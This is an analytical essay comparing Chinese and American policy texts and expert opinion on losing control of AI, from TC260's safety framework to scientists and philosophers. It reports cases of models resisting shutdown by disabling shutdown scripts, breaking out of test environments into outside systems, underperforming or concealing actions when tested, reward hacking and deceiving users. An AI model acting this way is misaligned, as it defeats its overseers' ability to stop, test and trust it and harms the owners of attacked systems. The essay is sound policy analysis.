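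The biggest change is in how TC260 classifies loss of control. In 2024 it treated a model's seizing of resources as a future ethical problem, but it now treats similar behaviour as a technical fault of present models. It lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the inherent risks of models, next to the tendency to make things up. To complete a task, it says, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

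A box in the text gives three cases, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- After receiving an instruction to shut down, some models carried on with their task by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some that detected a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise their scores, models exploited flaws in a test environment, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

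TC260 names no company, but the third case closely matches the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder in new ways to control AI, interrupt it and trust safety tests. The circuit breakers of 2025 depended on being able to do all three.

TC260 also discusses loss of control in two passages on applications. It says that an agent with a legitimate task may on its own form the intention to attack a computer network, which in serious cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It adds that where many robots work together, one that goes out of control may set off a chain of accidents. In its introduction to the risk categories, TC260 says that AI may "even" escape human control altogether, and it counts this among the derivative risks.

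| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four, none about control | A fifth, "preventing loss of control" | The fifth stays, and asks that AI always remain under human control |
| What could happen | AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | A sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | Models resist shutdown, deceive testers and attack outside systems; AI may escape human control |
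| When | In the future | In the future | Partly already reported |
| Response | Emergency controls in key sectors; registration above an unstated threshold | Circuit breakers, one-click control, human final decisions | Identities and limited permissions for agents, human approval of risky operations, repeated testing |

The response in 3.0 resembles the way a company manages staff. An appendix on agents fills about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. According to OhmyNews, it says that every agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that people should approve high-risk operations. Operators should also withdraw a retired agent's credentials and clear up any processes it left running. These measures suit agents that make mistakes or are hijacked, but they are weaker against the models described in TC260's own box, which got around their permissions.

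Chinese officials acknowledge that practice lags behind the Framework. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website, 央广网, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre as saying that regular professional testing of contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system would constrain companies, but the Framework can only recommend it.

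### Who is the Framework for?

If the Framework is mainly a diplomatic document, its warnings may be weak evidence of what Chinese specialists believe. Catherine Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, takes the English edition as a sign that it is, calling 3.0 "clearly aimed for Western audiences" in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But TC260 also published English texts of 1.0 and 2.0, so the translation does not distinguish 3.0 from earlier versions.

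Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience. They noted that the CAC launched it at a cybersecurity week for Chinese audiences rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Both versions were also followed by work on technical standards, which a document written only for foreigners would not need. Four months after 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

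The evidence is a little more mixed for version 3.0, because it appeared less than two weeks before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington. But TC260 has released every version during the same annual event in September, which explains the timing at least as well as the summit does.

### Rules for agents

In May 2026 the CAC, China's economic planner and its industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. They should tell users about decisions an agent makes on its own, and users should keep the final say.

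The phrase "loss of control" is less dramatic than it sounds, because *shikong* (失控) can describe a machine that stops behaving as intended as well as people losing their power over it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the university's centre for international security and strategy, notes that Chinese writing has no settled definition of the word for AI. Since nobody can "recover" from an AI that has permanently taken power, the remedies listed in the ministries' May policy show that it mostly concerns agents that malfunction and that people can still stop. Geopolitechs gives a related reading of the policy, in which Chinese regulators worry less about AI becoming "too smart" than about agents that can act on their own having effects throughout society.

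By September, the CAC was describing something closer to the severe kind of loss of control. Wang Lihong, a senior official there, said on 1 September that frontier models needed particular vigilance because they might escape their test environments, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems. According to CNA, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. Companies would have to comply with the standard, whereas the Framework only advises them. The standard is not yet final, so it is unclear how much it will say about deception or resistance to shutdown, and how much about ordinary data security.

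A wider law may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on AI legislation, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

### The state security minister's list

The day before TC260 released 3.0, the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace* posted an article by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. NDTV Profit calls it one of the clearest accounts of how Beijing assesses the dangers of AI. Chen's account differs a good deal from TC260's.

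His main concern was that "hostile forces" could endanger China's political system, institutions and official ideology by abusing AI. He gave deepfakes, social media bots and fabricated political rumours as examples of "cognitive warfare". He also worried about foreign spies using AI to collect state secrets, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, and countries using their lead in AI to monopolise standards. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

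People direct the AI in all these examples, so Chen's list is about misuse. The press accounts of his article mention no AI that escapes its makers' control. That focus is partly to be expected, because his ministry catches spies and protects the Party's rule. An American intelligence chief writing about AI would probably also begin with foreign adversaries. Chen's article is good evidence of what the security services care about but poor evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think is likely.

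Yet the CAC oversees both texts, which appeared within two days of each other. Its magazine carried Chen's warning about political rumours, and TC260 published its warning about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Both concerns evidently have backers inside the Chinese state, and which one takes priority depends on who is writing.

### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi's statements are short and have moved closer to the Framework's language. In April 2025, he called for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to NDTV, he said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks and that the technology should "always remain under human control". Thorbecke reports that he repeated the point about human control to Trump in September 2026.

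"Intrinsic" and "derivative" are two of TC260's three categories of risk. TC260 added the derivative category in 2025, and Xi used the same two words a year later. The influence may also run the other way, or both may draw on the same stock phrases. In the fifth principle of version 3.0, TC260 calls for risk warning and emergency response systems, as Xi did in 2025. The principle ends with a call for AI to always be under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), which is nearly the same sentence Xi used in July.

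Xi's endorsement makes the subject safe for officials to raise. It clarifies little about the danger, because "under human control" could mean an approval button in an office program or a ban on systems that nobody can reliably shut down. Xi has not said publicly how likely he thinks a loss of control is. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Chinese leaders use the phrase readily because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A leader could therefore sincerely want control over AI without sharing scientists' reasons for fearing that control will fail.

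### How much weight does each text carry?

A Chinese document can have legal force without political weight, or the reverse, and neither makes it good evidence of what experts think.

The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI have the most legal force of the texts that cover AI models generally. CNA notes that Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 until those rules were final. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They don't list loss of control among these concerns.

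NDTV calls the May 2026 policy a set of guidelines, while CNA describes rules that "require" things of developers. "Require" may overstate the policy's force, because Chinese ministries often issue guidelines that set out what they expect and leave penalties to other rules. The policy is the firmest official recognition of loss of control as a risk, although only in the milder, operational sense.

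The Framework has no penalties, which makes it weaker than a rule, but it is stronger than an ordinary report because companies may have reasons to follow it. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television transcript on a Hangzhou news site, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a ruler (尺子) with which regulators can measure a company. He adds that customers may trust a company more if it follows the guide.

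The severe kind of loss of control used to be the last item on the Framework's list and now appears in the preface and in a principle. The Framework still covers information control. According to OhmyNews, the risks in 3.0 include cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security. TC260 also lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI infrastructure. The application risks began with the safety of information and content in 1.0, but in 3.0 they begin with agents, followed by robots and cyberattacks. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, but here it is consistent with the new appendix and the new policy on agents.

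A speech by Xi carries the most political weight, because ministries and provincial governments look to his words when deciding what to work on. But it does not bind companies, has the least detail, and is not written to show what scientists believe. A signed article such as Chen's commits the minister and perhaps his ministry. Articles in Party journals such as *Qiushi* carry more political weight than a minister's article because the journal belongs to the Central Committee, but they too may be used to test or promote an idea before the leadership has decided on it.

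The Framework is the best evidence of expert opinion among these documents because specialists drafted much of it, but it may understate their concerns. Sheehan and Singer judged that China's leaders at that time gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", so a committee that works for them had a reason to tone down its greatest worries. Since TC260 still wrote that AI may be accelerating beyond human control, at least some of its members probably take the idea seriously.

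Observers also disagree about how much academics influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe them as a main channel for policy ideas. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate on AI governance has little effect on policy, and the CAC uses the Framework's yearly updates to keep its influence while holding off on new binding law. The record fits both accounts, since scientists' ideas about loss of control reached the Framework quickly, but few have gone beyond it in two years.

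### American federal texts

The nearest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It is also voluntary, and is older than any version of the Chinese Framework. According to *When AI Runs Itself*, a National Law Review article for lawyers, NIST advises organisations to decide who oversees their AI systems, and its practical safety measures include "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems".

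NIST recommends a shutdown measure similar to TC260's one-click control but presents it differently. NIST's advice is for organisations of any size and sector, and it treats shutdown as good engineering, like an emergency stop on a machine. TC260's guide has, since its first version, described an AI that might resist being stopped. Anyone who compared only the two national guides would conclude that the Chinese authorities worry more about loss of control than the American ones do.

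National Law Review's main criticism applies to both governments' guides. It argues that most frameworks assume a person can observe an AI system, judge what it is doing and intervene in time, and that this may stop being true as AI systems build their own successors. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer didn't notice what its agents were doing until another company, one of the targets, began tracking the attack. 3.0 comes closer to acknowledging the problem because it covers models that evade tests and disable shutdown scripts, but it still relies mainly on testing and human approval.

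China's national government has described the danger of losing control of AI in detail but does not yet require companies to prepare for its severe form. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would do the same with NIST's advice. But the United States already has a binding state law, California's SB 53, that mentions escape from control and requires the largest companies to prepare for the severe form. The White House has opposed such laws.

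OhmyNews draws a bigger contrast, saying that American debate about AI risk concerns technology that escapes people, and that Congress is discussing audits, shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence. In China, it argues, the danger is technology that escapes the order of state and society. That description of China fits Chen's article well but not 3.0, in which models that refuse to shut down escape their users and developers in any country. The longer Chinese list of risks mostly adds political concerns to the ones Americans discuss, and TC260 kept loss of control on it.

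### The Washington summit

On 14 September 2026, days before Xi travelled to Washington, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, CNA reports. He was speaking after leading Americans in the industry had called for slower development. The next day he said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), from the Indian news network ETV Bharat, adds that he took "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, again using the Framework's vocabulary, and that he cited the new version by name. He objected to the proposed slowdown and the people proposing it, but he did not deny the risk.

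The summit produced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, and a continuing dialogue. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, by the American account, both sides accepted the term "super intelligence" for that dialogue. The Chinese statement a day later called it simply an AI dialogue. The two sides are due to meet again by November.

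Thorbecke doubts that the channel will do much. Crisis lines between the two countries have failed before. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to call its Chinese counterparts and Beijing declined. Such a line is also used only after something has gone wrong. She would prefer direct exchanges between companies and researchers, who understand the systems better than diplomats do.

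Her criticism is sound for the severe scenario, because if an AI made the sudden leap that TC260 described in 2025, a report to the other capital would probably come too late. But the channel suits the cases that officials in both countries have had to deal with. When an agent breaks out of a test in one country and into a company's servers in another, the first country could quickly tell the victim that the attacker is a runaway program and not a foreign army.

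## What do scientists and company leaders say, and how divided are they?

Experts' own papers, speeches and interviews show their views more clearly than documents written by committee. Readers of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, can't tell which of its drafters fear a loss of control and which merely accepted the sentence about it. In China, one scientist tells diplomats that superintelligence could end humanity, while some philosophers think the idea of a machine escaping its makers is confused. Most heads of Chinese AI companies say little about either view. American opinion varies about as widely.

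### Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao

Zeng Yi makes the bleakest argument of any prominent Chinese scientist. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought that doing so might take decades. MIRI's memo quotes the speech. Zeng has also asked why a superintelligence should be kind to humans when humans can't be kind to other species. He concluded that the main obstacle to living alongside such a system is people rather than AI.

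His argument doesn't require a hostile machine. He cites humanity's treatment of animals as evidence that great intelligence doesn't bring kindness, and he thinks engineers haven't managed to build in concern for people by other means. But a system with no reason to protect people may also have no reason to harm them, so the argument needs something more, such as competition for resources. Zeng mentioned in a 2024 interview that many people expect such competition.

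Zeng has since become more specific. In January 2026 he told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that present safety methods will probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it together. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that Zeng also recommended following Xi Jinping's plan for global AI governance, and takes this as a sign that he is aligned with the Party's international strategy. Colville may be right, but eight months later China's foreign ministry objected when Americans called for slower development. Zeng used stronger language that same month, writing in a research paper he shared with CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the "hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day.

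"Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," Andrew Yao said in June 2025, and he asked for attention to "existential risks". Researchers can already test for such deception. The usual argument for his prediction is that developers correct a model by watching what it does and retraining it if they dislike what they see. A model that pursues some goal and can predict how its testers will react therefore does better by behaving well while they are watching. Once models can do this, a model that passes its tests may be safe or may only be good at passing tests.

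Some evidence now supports Yao. In early 2026, Yoshua Bengio told Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to signs such as deception, cheating and models recognising when someone is testing them. Reuters reported in September that Chinese AI agents had also deceived users and concealed failures in tests.

In January 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind studied deception with Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 because these models withhold facts about censored political subjects that they can be made to reveal. This well-known case is useful for building lie detectors, but it provides little evidence about whether deception appears by itself as models improve, since the lies come from training that the developers chose.

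Concern about catastrophic AI risk predates the current models. In 2020 Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's "Great Firewall" of internet censorship, wrote that AI systems might evolve to the point of defending their "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin quote his conclusion that such systems would harm people to protect themselves, with disastrous results for humanity.

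### Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the official middle

Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety group within TC260, treats loss of control as a problem for engineers and standard-setters. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. At its first meeting in March 2026, Zhou asked members to start "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and to explore ways for countries to accept each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). His deputies in the group include people from the national computer emergency team and from a research institute of the police ministry.

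Zhou's best-known idea is the "45-degree law", which he and colleagues at the laboratory set out in a December 2024 paper. They argue that a model's safety should improve in step with its ability, following the diagonal on a graph of safety against ability, and that today's systems are well below that line. Unlike Zeng's call to slow the race, the rule doesn't require anyone to stop. It also assumes that safety can be measured on a scale comparable with ability, and nobody has such a scale yet.

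In 2025, researchers at Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure the danger by testing about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed the laboratory's red lines, though some reasoning models reached its early-warning zone for copying themselves or deceiving people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in his newsletter Import AI that the researchers' concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. The laboratory also trains its own InternLM models, so Zhou, like Dario Amodei at Anthropic, is both building the technology and warning about it.

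Xue Lan focuses more on institutions than on mechanisms. At the April 2026 meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, while Xue, on the same panel, complained that international agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". In the *People's Daily* in December 2025, Xue called for "people-centered" AI and pointed to the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization. He and Gao Qiqi of Fudan University also co-authored the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks, which gives a starker warning.

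Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could lead to a loss of control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. The think tank's researchers and Zeng could agree on how control might fail and still differ over timing. Experts who expect a long wait can still be concerned. Ya-Qin Zhang said in December 2025 that AI would need at least another 20 years to match humans, yet he has signed more warnings than any other scientist in China.

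### Chinese critics of the idea

Some of the firmest Chinese rejections of the idea that humans could lose control of AI come from Marxist philosophers. Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in 2026 that human thought and AI differ in essence. He wrote that human thought grows out of social life, practical activity and history, and includes a person's awareness of being a subject, and that AI has none of these. Wang concedes that AI can "greatly surpass" human thought, but concludes that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it". Cowhig (2026) translated the article on his blog as *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*.

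Even if this argument shows that AI lacks a human kind of mind, it doesn't show that people can control AI, because a system can resist shutdown without being self-aware. People also often lose control of things they have made. Marx's own account of alienation describes workers whose products come to rule over them, which gives a Marxist some reason to worry about machines.

Other Marxists answer that objection by blaming capitalism. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan argues that all of AI's benefits and risks come from how people apply it, which depends on how a society organises production. In a 2022 article, Wang Shuixing, a professor at Jiangxi Normal University, calls the "singularity" and the "end of humanity" counterfactual. He attributes AI's harms to its capitalist use and predicts that AI will end wage labour and the capitalist class rather than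 the human race.

Yuan's theory can be tested. If the danger comes from capitalism, the same training methods should cause less trouble in a socialist country. Engineers on Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without doing the job, is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". They were describing a property of training, which should hold whoever owns the computers. Yuan could reply that Alibaba is a private company selling into a market, but then his theory gives little reason to think that existing Chinese AI is safer.

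Another objection comes from Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, who argues that science-fiction films misrepresent the technology and cause needless panic. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, similarly told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that the people who build AI in the West grew up on stories of a utopia after AGI, and that this shapes how they talk about the technology. The source of a fear or hope doesn't settle whether it is correct, and the case of models disabling their own shutdown scripts is not fictional.

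Not all Chinese philosophers share this confidence. Yang Qingfeng, also at Fudan, argued in the November 2025 issue of *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), one of China's leading academic journals, that AI is not simply a tool that keeps getting better. He sees breaks in the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. At one, a tool becomes an agent, and at another, it becomes something that knows things in its own right. In his view, a superintelligence would be a new kind of actor that people have to live with.

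Writers who use orthodox Marxist language can also be concerned about controlling AI. In a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading society, Zhou Li begins, like the Marxist critics, by calling AI a human-made tool and a product of labour. He then describes experiments in which leading models hid information, exploited loopholes and tended to avoid shutdown, and says these results call for a high degree of vigilance.

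### What Chinese company leaders say

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said far more about building AGI than about whether humanity would survive it. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed Liang was committed to building AGI. But Liang co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. That could mean only that an agent might cheat on a coding task, so the word doesn't show what Liang thinks about extinction.

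Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies now debate. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. His premise is reasonable, since some dangers appear only in very capable systems, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. If American laboratories have already encountered the danger, Chinese developers could learn from their reports without reproducing it.

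The premise is also out of date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity exercise, according to Frontier Security, an American firm. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents that used network access in unintended ways and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None of those papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging an outsider's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Chinese companies have either had only milder incidents or published only the milder ones.

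Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in November 2025 that AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time". His reassurance is compatible with the paper by Alibaba's Qwen engineers, because a model can exploit a badly chosen goal long before it is smarter than the people who chose it.

Silence from other company heads is hard to interpret. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, suspects that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the American laboratories' work on alignment and security. A company with that strategy would say little about loss of control even if its founder were very worried about it.

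Companies' disclosures show how they behave, but are no better guide to private opinion. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so its count doesn't measure how far the two industries differ. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

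### The same dispute in North America

Stuart Russell said in January 2025 that the race to build AGI was a race towards the edge of a cliff, because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people. He thinks the trouble begins when engineers give a machine a fixed goal that leaves out something people care about. The machine pursues the goal anyway, and it has a reason to resist shutdown because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals.

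Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues set out the reasoning in 2016 as the "off-switch game". Let *u* be the value to people of an action the machine plans to take. The machine doesn't know *u* exactly. If it acts without asking, the result is worth E[*u*] on average. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it proposes the action and lets a person veto it, the result is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] on average, because the person stops the action whenever *u* is negative.

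If the person judges *u* correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two choices. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, while deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person vetoes the action when it would do harm. A machine that is certain of *u* gains nothing from deferring, which is why Russell distrusts fixed goals. If the machine can deceive the person, as Yao expects, the veto loses much of its value.

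Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people can keep a more intelligent machine submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Hinton, in Canada, and Zeng, in China, hold nearly the same position. Both think that human survival depends on a superintelligence caring about people, and that nobody yet knows how to make it care.

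Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that engineers should build AI so that it can only pursue goals people set, within limits that include empathy and submission to humans. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and he doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun and Wang Weiguang both expect people to stay in control, but LeCun at least proposes a design that others can build and test, whereas Wang infers control from the fact that people made the machine.

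Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 2025 that hopes of imminent superintelligence were a fever dream. But he signed the 2023 pause letter and has pressed for strict regulation, because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous too. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 fits his worry about as well as it fits Hinton's, since an agent can do a lot of damage without being superintelligent.

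The American argument closest to the Chinese Marxists' is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes can keep it under control. Like Yuan, they think most of the risk comes from how institutions use the technology, but they don't blame capitalism. They recommend making society more resilient.

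Dario Amodei is harder to place because he fears AI but runs a company, Anthropic, that sells it. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, but wrote that the slowdown "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic has also listed existential dangers among the risks in its prospectus for investors. No head of a major Chinese developer is known for making a comparable public argument. Part of the reason may be that some of Amodei's readers admire such warnings, while in Beijing the state newspaper *China Daily* called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

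### What matching quotations can show

Wasil and Durgin compared statements from the two countries in 2024, and many readers take the result as evidence that the experts agree. For China, the researchers started with the usual term for AGI (通用人工智能), which led them to other search terms, including those for existential risk (生存风险) and alignment (对齐). They favoured officials and senior scholars likely to advise the government. For the United States, they looked mostly for statements by policymakers or testimony to official bodies.

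The search terms limited much of what could be found. A Chinese engineer who described the same danger as a software fault would not have turned up. The search also covered only statements that acknowledge the danger. Applied to Western experts, the same rule would include Hinton and omit LeCun.

Even the most similar warnings differ in substance. Fang warns about machines that defend their right to survive, and Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that a goal can imply "a survival objective". But Bengio, like Russell, thinks the problem can arise from an ordinary goal, while Fang describes something that systems might evolve towards. An engineer who believed Bengio would test today's models for resistance to shutdown, while one who believed Fang might wait for signs of evolution.

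Wasil and Durgin's summary is more modest than the claims others use it to support. They attribute concern about existential risk in China to "some influential minority" of scholars. They also list a difference that the matching quotations obscure. Chinese standards call for companies to suspend a user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, and the American statements contain nothing similar.

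### Is existential risk marginal among Chinese engineers?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks that experts in the two countries largely agree about the dangers and mainly differ in how they frame them. In September 2026, his colleague Kwan Yee Ng told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for Chinese companies and officials, but that the two countries could share advice on cybersecurity and work together to keep AI away from terrorists.

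Alibaba's paper on reward hacking is good evidence for Tse's view. It deals with the flaw at the centre of Russell's argument, a machine pursuing a goal that its designers got slightly wrong, but treats it as a problem of how to reward coding agents. A search of Chinese papers for the word "extinction" would miss it. Researchers who agree about the flaw can still disagree about its consequences. LeCun, for example, accepts that badly specified goals cause trouble but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

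Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months, on subjects such as misuse in biology and tests for "power-seeking". Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. ChinaTalk describes the field as still growing in 2026, and attributes about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database to Shanghai AI Laboratory.

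Fifteen papers a month is enough to make up a real field of research, but it is a very small part of Chinese AI research. The count doesn't directly measure what researchers believe, since someone can study how to make a model forget dangerous chemistry without expecting a catastrophe. It also depends on Concordia's judgment about which papers belong, and no American count uses the same rules. Comparing the two countries would require both counts as a share of all AI papers in each country.

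The opposing view is that fear of extinction is marginal in Chinese technical culture. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by China Media Project, gives the best reason to believe it. Ten of the 17 companies that signed voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to national standards in which safety largely means political content. A set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that was important in drafting the standards, checks whether a model will answer that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that public artwork can be a form of extremism. Many engineers at Chinese companies probably spend their daily work on "safety" making models pass tests like these.

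That shows what regulators demand, and it may well shape what engineers think about, but it doesn't show that engineers have considered loss of control and rejected it. Similarly, an American engineer who blocks instructions for making drugs isn't expressing a view about superintelligence. China Media Project is also describing company compliance, while most of the people Tse has in mind work in universities and state laboratories, so both accounts can be right about the people they describe.

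Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave Thompson a subtler version of the marginal view. He said that everybody in the United States thinks about AI in terms of AGI, so they immediately treat each accident or mathematical breakthrough as evidence of how close it is. China's political leaders, he said, evaluate the same events without that conclusion in mind. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference drew a similar contrast between the Western emphasis on superintelligence and the Chinese debate.

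The number of AI risk specialists in China may depend as much on jobs as on beliefs. ChinaTalk reports that a graduate there who worries about AI risk still has to find a "real" job, because so few paid posts exist for working on it. If so, fewer people in China specialize in AI risk than would like to. In a 2024 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment made the case that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks. It relied on research papers, public statements and official documents, which people without a post seldom write.

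### Are the countries more divided inside than from each other?

The positions that people defend in public are easy to match across the Pacific.

| View | China | United States and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival | Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao | Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton |
| The danger is real, and development and safety work should advance together | Zhou Bowen | Dario Amodei |
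| People will be able to keep AI under control | Wang Weiguang | Yann LeCun |
| Harm comes mainly from how society uses AI | Yuan Wei, Wang Shuixing | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

The table shows that opinion in each country covers nearly the whole range, but not how many people hold each view. People in the same row can also have very different reasons, as Wang Weiguang and LeCun do.

Comparing the disagreement within each country to the gap between them requires survey data. Suppose equal numbers of researchers in the two countries rate their agreement with the statement "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" from 1 to 5. Suppose the two averages are 0.3 apart and the standard deviation within each country is 1.2, meaning that a typical answer lies a bit over one point from the average. The variance between the countries is then (0.3/2)² = 0.0225, against 1.2² = 1.44 within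 them, so nationality would account for about 1.5 percent of all the variation in the answers. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen researcher from the less worried country would agree with the statement more strongly than one from the other country about 57 percent of the time.

The 0.3-point gap is hypothetical, but academics and industry researchers in Severin Field's survey differed by that much on that statement, while safety researchers and industry researchers differed by 2 points. Even if American and Chinese experts differed by 2 points, nationality would account for only about 41 percent of the variation in their answers. Their averages would have to be more than 2.4 points apart, on a scale that spans only 4 points, for answers to vary more between the countries than within them.

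Expert views almost certainly vary more within each country than between the two, but this is less informative than it sounds, because the same would probably be true of Norway and Brazil. An average difference between countries can matter even if it is small compared with the variation within them. Policy often depends on the most worried tenth of a profession, and a modest difference in the average can mean that one country has many more experts who are that worried.

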